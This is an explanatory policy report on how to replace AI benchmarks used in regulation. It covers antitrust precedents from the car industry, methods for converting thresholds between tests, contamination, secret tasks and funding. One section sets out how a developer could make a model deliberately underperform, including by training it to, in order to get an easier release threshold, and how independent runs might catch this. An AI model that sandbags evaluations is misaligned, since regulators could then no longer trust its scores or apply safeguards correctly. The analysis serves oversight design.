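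The companies settled in October 1969 without admitting anything. A grand jury had already investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1969). States and cities tried to block the settlement because they wanted a judgment or an admission they could use to claim damages, but the judge refused to let them join the case. Courts later dismissed suits by 22 states and others over an alleged 16-year conspiracy, according to *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1976).

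The settlement at first barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from taking joint positions before regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) later narrowed it. Carmakers still could not agree to delay pollution controls or to limit one another's decisions about when to install them. But they could do joint research, and they could send a regulator a joint statement as long as they did not agree to withhold individual ones. They could also submit a proposed agreement to the Justice Department and go ahead if it consented in writing.

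### The European diesel case

The European case also began with legitimate technical cooperation. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss urea injection, which they needed to comply with EU NOx limits, according to the law firm Ashurst. The urea solution, sold as AdBlue, sits in a separate tank that someone has to refill. Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more of the solution, so the car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

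Between 2009 and 2014 the companies coordinated the sizes of these tanks and the distance between refills, and exchanged figures for average AdBlue consumption. Each then knew that its rivals would not compete by cleaning exhaust much better than the law required. The Commission imposed €875 million in fines for this conduct in 2021. DieselNet reports that it was the first EU cartel decision based solely on restricting technical development, with no price fixing or division of markets. Because this kind of case was new, the Commission reduced every company's fine, by 20% according to the law firm Kramer Levin.

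The Commission's 2019 charges against the companies also covered particle filters for petrol cars, according to Wolters Kluwer, but its final decision covered only the urea systems.

On the day of the decision, the Commission's competition department also wrote to the companies about cooperation it saw no reason to investigate further. The letter, published under the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), gives only the department's view. The companies had standardised the opening of the AdBlue tank so that any bottle or pump would fit, which saved customers money without making the exhaust treatment less effective. They had written joint minimum quality requirements for parts, but each company could still demand more. They had also discussed where drivers would refill, which the department accepted as long as they shared data on expected demand only in anonymous, combined form.

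### A shared test or an agreement not to compete

The two cases suggest how a court or competition authority might view agreements about AI tests, although neither case involved AI:

| What the AI developers agree | Closest vehicle precedent | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| To use the same tasks, tools and scoring | The standard AdBlue tank opening | Low |
| To run at least certain tests, with each free to run more | Minimum quality requirements for parts | Low |
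| To share records of test failures with names removed and results combined | Anonymous data on AdBlue demand | Low |
| To propose a test to a government together | Joint statements to regulators | Low |
| Not to make models safer than the test requires | Coordinated AdBlue tank sizes | High |
| Not to release improved models before a certain date | Agreed delays in fitting pollution controls | High |

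A common test can increase competition, because customers can compare results more easily and developers have a reason to beat their rivals' scores. The risk to competition grows when an agreement limits the product, when it is released or how far a company may exceed the minimum.

Replacing a test is harder. Each company would be tempted to keep advertising its scores on the old test, so the companies might agree to stop publishing them. But that agreement would limit what competitors tell their customers, and a court might object even if the old scores were misleading. It would be safer for an independent body to withdraw the old test, or for each company to promise to publish its new score and decide for itself whether to keep publishing the old one.

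On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that they had agreed to slow the development of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements instead of leaked documents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company did not need to wait for one. OpenAI then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

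The suit is about pace and doesn't challenge shared tests, but it gives company lawyers a reason to be cautious about any joint plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that companies can do more than the debate suggests, and that several legal routes already give them some protection for joint safety work.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a special exemption, though many wanted guidance from the authorities. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. One suggested a standard-setting organisation. Another warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

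A legal duty would give firmer protection than any of these. A company that uses a test because the law requires it has not agreed with its competitors to use it. The plaintiffs in the September suit stress that no agency compelled the companies to coordinate. The White House accord is voluntary, so it would not change that.

### Capture, cost and speed

Large developers could shape a common test to suit themselves. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that they want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". In October the administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's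 *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Yet Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force overseeing the accord, under which six large companies meet to set standards.

Large AI developers could come to dominate the body that writes a common test, as the industry's majority at the UN meetings on the WLTP suggests. But they already choose which scores to publish and which tests to run before release, so a common test would give them less freedom than they have now if they do not control that body. Independent evaluators would need a vote on the protocol and enough funding to attend meetings regularly.

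A common test would cost small developers a larger share of their revenue. If a full set of evaluations and an audit cost $2 million, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 0.4% of it, while one with $10 million would spend 20%. Revenue thresholds like New York's avoid this problem, but they let a small company with a very capable model keep the easier test. Mercedes-Benz benefited from a similar gap when it sold engines built to the old standard after its American competitors had changed their engines. A public body could instead test small developers' most capable models at its own expense.

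The most serious objection to writing a test into law is that laws change slowly. The WLTP took more than six years to negotiate, while OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after less than five months. The US Congress tied the legal fuel-economy standard for cars to test procedures from 1975, and EPA still cannot replace them. A law for AI could avoid this delay by requiring developers to take the current version of a test and naming a body to keep it up to date. That body could replace a broken test without waiting for new legislation, but the companies it tests would also have much more reason to try to influence it.

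## Applying the vehicle regulators' transition steps to an AI test

Suppose AI developers had to add safeguards before releasing any model that scored at least 80% on SWE-bench Verified, and a new rule then replaced that test with a private coding test for release decisions. PortBench is a realistic replacement. The US government built it and keeps it private, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result.

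That 80% rule is invented. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum explains that real safety frameworks often define their limits in words, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. A developer with such a limit has no score to convert, so it would have to decide again which result on the new test indicates the capability.

| Step | Current practice in AI | Proposed or missing |
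|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Evaluators audit benchmarks and publish the faults | Agreed grounds for withdrawing a test |
| Running both tests | Evaluators give some models both tests | Enough shared models for a reliable conversion |
| Conversion | Researchers put models and benchmarks on one scale | Converting a threshold for release decisions |
| Baseline | A government evaluator measures some models itself | A baseline that developers cannot influence |
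| Switch date | Each organisation chooses its own | One date for all developers |
| Checks after release | One developer has compared its predictions with real use | Similar checks by outsiders |
| Payment | Developers and public institutes fund their own tests | A shared fund |

### Deciding when to withdraw a test

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified after its own audit, but neither it nor its rivals had a rule for how many faults were too many. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes seven grounds for withdrawing a benchmark, including scores near the maximum, contamination and a high rate of wrong answers. The benchmark's creators or a public body would publish the reasons, a timetable, any alternative tests and advice on how to read past results. Developers could appeal. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office could keep a list of withdrawn tests and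 set a deadline for companies to update their documents.

The proposal sets no numerical limits. A fixed limit would leave less to argue about when release decisions depend on a test. If a review began whenever an audit found faults in at least 10% of the tasks, SWE-bench Verified would have been reviewed, because about 16% of its tasks had serious flaws. MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, would not qualify, because about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. But reviewers found errors in 57% of the questions they checked in its virology section, so the rule should also allow a body to withdraw part of a test.

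### Running both tests on the same models

CAISI has already run both tests on at least seven models, though not to convert a threshold. The scores below come from its GLM-5.2 assessment and from an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI (2026) published in May:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (old) | PortBench (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
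| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

The new test is harder for the models, spreads their scores further apart, and changes their order. Opus 4.8 is 6 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on the old test and 17 points behind it on the new one.

School examiners link two exams through questions or pupils that both have in common. Models make good links because, unlike most pupils, they can sit every exam (*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, 2025). But seven models are too few. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) estimated from two pairs of old and new benchmarks that it would take 23 to 31 shared models to detect that a new test had stretched or compressed the old scale by 10%. Fewer than 23 might be enough if evaluators chose models of very different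 ability.

### Putting both tests on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to compare models that have taken different tests. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

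Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points does not convert scores on one test to scores on another, because the tests' slopes differ. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes a newer version of the statistical model, gives the example of two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. An AI model slightly below their difficulty should score just under 50% on both, but one five points higher on Epoch's scale should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

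Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores, without using release dates or computing power. The typical error was about 10 percentage points. Some of that error arises because one number cannot describe everything a model can do. On SWE-bench Verified, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse.

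The scale is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero, while Epoch AI now fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. A regulator would therefore have to set a level rather than copy the EU's percentage cuts from a baseline, because "15% less capable" has no clear meaning.

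CAISI applies a related formula to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks, so it could remove broken tasks before comparing models. But *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) notes that psychologists designed these methods for human exams, which have many more test-takers and far fewer questions. AI models' abilities may also fall into clusters.

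### Converting the 80% threshold

For two tests, the formula of Ho and colleagues reduces to a straight line between the logarithms of the odds of success:

ln(new ÷ (1 − new)) = a + b × ln(old ÷ (1 − old))

Here b is the new test's slope divided by the old one's, and a reflects the difference in difficulty. CAISI's seven pairs of scores are enough for an illustration:

1. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39.
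2. The line that best fits the seven pairs has b = 1.30 and a = −1.48.
3. The new value is therefore 1.30 × 1.39 − 1.48 = 0.33.
4. This corresponds to odds of about 1.4 to 1, or a score of 58%.

The converted threshold is 58% on PortBench. The three models that reached the old threshold also reach the new one, and so does Opus 4.6, which had missed the old one by a point.

With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval for the threshold runs from 46% to 69%. At 69%, neither Opus model would need the extra safeguards. A cautious regulator could choose 46%, which would still not require the safeguards for any of the other three models in the table. The calculation also treats the old scores as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger. Costa acknowledges the same simplification in his own comparisons.

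### How contamination moves the threshold

Contamination raises scores on the old test but not on a private new one. Suppose memorised answers raised one model's score from 80% to 87%, and raised the other models' odds of success in the same proportion. If regulators set the 80% threshold before the contamination, they meant 80% without memorised answers. A model of that ability now scores 87% on the old test, which the line converts to 73% on the new one. Converting 80% directly would set the new threshold at 58%, and so impose safeguards on models that the old rule was never meant to cover.

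For a minimum requirement, such as the share of harmful requests that a model must refuse, the same error would make the rule too lenient. If regulators chose 80% recently, after seeing contaminated scores, 58% may be the level they intended. They therefore need to know when and why someone set the old threshold, as well as its value.

Contamination that differs between developers is harder to correct. On PortBench, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 12 points below the line's prediction, and GPT-5.5 scored 18 points above it. Opus 4.8 may have memorised more of the old test, or the two models may be good at different kinds of programming, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

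Ho and colleagues looked for a general effect by comparing benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with benchmarks whose results they do not. Models seemed slightly more capable on the published benchmarks, by about two months' progress, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. An average over many benchmarks could also miss severe contamination of one. Evaluators could reduce the bias by removing tasks that models have memorised, or by linking the tests through other benchmarks as well.

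### How METR replaced its own tasks

METR has already changed a widely used test and published both sets of results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or a model could easily cheat. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR then estimated the time horizons of 14 models again, including these:

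| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Older models' results fell and newer models' rose, so METR's estimate of the time horizon's doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Costa compared seven models and found that each doubling of the horizon on the old tasks corresponded to multiplying it by about 2.3 on the new ones, with a margin of error from just over 2 to 2.6. A regulator that used one fixed multiplier to convert a time-horizon threshold from the old tasks to the new ones would probably get it wrong for either weak or strong models.

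METR changed its testing software at the same time, but measured the effect of that change separately by running five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. The effect was fairly small, although GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. Measuring it separately is good practice because otherwise a change of software could look like a change in the models.

METR had old estimates for 33 models but could not rerun them all, because developers had withdrawn some and others would have needed major changes to the software. Two were about to become unavailable, so METR ran them on the new tasks before it had finished moving to the new system. Evaluators planning an overlap should test old models before they become unavailable.

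Published results can change even when the tasks stay the same. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A rule based on such scores should state which version of the calculation applies.

### Underperforming to win an easier threshold

METR's estimates did not set anyone's legal threshold, so developers had little reason to interfere with them. A conversion used for release decisions would give them a reason to. Suppose a regulator converted the threshold separately for each developer, as the EU did for carmakers. One developer's model would score 80% on the old test and 58% on the new one if tested honestly. During the overlap, the developer gives the model too little computing time on the old test, and the score falls to 74%.

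The regulator then treats 74% on the old test as equal to 58% on the new one. With the same slope as before, the old 80% threshold becomes about 68%. Later models that score between 58% and 68% avoid the extra safeguards. If the threshold were a minimum safety score, the developer would instead have the model underperform on the new test, much as carmakers inflated their first WLTP results.

A single conversion for all developers would weaken this incentive. In the seven-model example, cutting one mid-ranking model's old score by 6 points raises the common threshold only from 58% to 59%. But three of the seven models come from Anthropic, so the regulator would also need to limit how much any one developer's models counted.

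Independent runs would prevent the simplest manipulation. CAISI sets the token budget, which limits how much a model can read and write, and chooses the software through which the model works. For its July assessment, it tested American models with their external safety filters off, to measure the most they could do. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers and reproduced some of the developers' results to check for errors in its set-up.

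The regulator should use only these measured scores, not the ones developers declare. The two can differ even when nobody cheats. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, software and budgets. Results also depend on which tests are chosen. DeepSeek's published results put its V4 Pro model about level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI's tests put it level with one released eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick them to suit the result.

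Independent runs would not stop a developer from training a model to underperform. A regulator could compare a suspicious score with the score predicted from the model's results on other benchmarks. But such predictions are typically off by about 10 points, so a 6-point shortfall would easily go unnoticed.

The best protection is to set the baseline before anyone can gain from changing it. CAISI's existing scores are useful for this because CAISI ran the tests before there was a conversion for developers to influence. Costa also recommends repeatedly testing the same group of open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so their developers cannot withdraw or alter the copies that evaluators hold.

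### The switch date and later checks

A body with the authority to set a date would have to balance speed against accuracy. The overlap cannot last for years, because AI tests quickly become too easy. METR had nearly exhausted its new tasks within weeks of publishing the first results, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). But even at one to two weeks per model, METR's usual minimum, testing 25 models one after another would take about six months to a year.

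The body could save time by running models in parallel and by collecting most of the shared scores before announcing the change. From a set date, every newly released model would take the new test. Models already on sale could keep their old results, labelled with the test version. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend showing the version beside every score, so that readers do not compare results from different tests.

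After release, the body would need to check that the new test still predicted real performance. Williams and colleagues made this check for simulated deployment, but outsiders lack the data to do the same. A public evaluator could at least give the released model newly written tasks of similar difficulty. If the model did much worse on them than on the original private tasks, the originals had probably leaked.

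### Secret and rotating tasks

PortBench and some of METR's tasks are already private. Keeping a test private prevents most contamination, but an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers to test a closed model. When METR tests open-weight models through outside companies, it requires those companies not to keep its private tasks.

Secrecy reduces outside scrutiny of the kind that exposed faults in SWE-bench Pro. For example, *How to game the METR plot* used METR's published task data to show that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours. Much of the progress in METR's results for 2025 fell in that range. If METR had kept this information secret, readers would have had to trust the estimates.

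Evaluators can give up some secrecy without losing all of its benefits. CAISI suggests publishing records of models' attempts at a representative sample of tasks and keeping the rest private. Outside reviewers can also inspect confidential evidence, though readers still have to trust the reviewers. METR did this for part of an Anthropic risk report, and tried to mark which conclusions in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* depended on such evidence.

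Rotating the tasks would let outsiders examine the ones behind earlier decisions, though with a delay. For example, a body with 200 private tasks could replace 50 every six months and publish the 50 it retired. It would use the other 150 to compare results across the old and new versions. A faulty task could affect releases for up to two years before anyone outside saw it. The tasks that stayed longest would be the most likely to leak, so the body would have to check whether models had suddenly improved on them.

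### What testing costs and who could pay

Running a coding benchmark can be cheap. CAISI gives a model a budget of 500,000 tokens for each SWE-bench Verified task, counting some kinds of token more heavily than others. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's output price of $3.48 per million tokens, using the full budget on all 489 of CAISI's tasks would cost about $850. More expensive models and repeated runs would multiply that figure.

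Human labor costs more. METR launches about 1,000 runs for each model, and people have to check the suspicious ones. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro took 1,430 reviews by engineers, five for each of 286 tasks. If each review took an hour and cost $100, the audit would have cost $143,000 in engineers' time. Writing new tasks and timing people on them adds to the cost. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest.

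No common fund pays for the transition described here, so what follows is a proposal. Suppose that a shared programme costs $12 million a year and covers three developers with annual revenues of $50 billion, $9 billion and $1 billion:

| Method | Largest developer | Middle developer | Smallest developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fees | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Levy of 0.02% of revenue | $10 million | $1.8 million | $0.2 million |
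| Public funding | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |

Charging every developer the same fee is simple, but it takes 0.4% of the smallest developer's revenue and only 0.008% of the largest's. If developers could also choose their evaluator, the evaluator would have a reason to please them, just as Europe's vehicle testing services had reason to please carmakers. Public funding avoids that dependence, but taxpayers would pay for tests of commercial products, and a government could cut the budget just when a test needed replacing.

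A levy seems the best way to pay for shared work such as writing and auditing tasks, if a public body collects it and the amount does not depend on test results. Developers could pay separately for the computing time their own models use. The largest developer would still supply most of the money, so paying more should not give it extra votes on which tasks to include.
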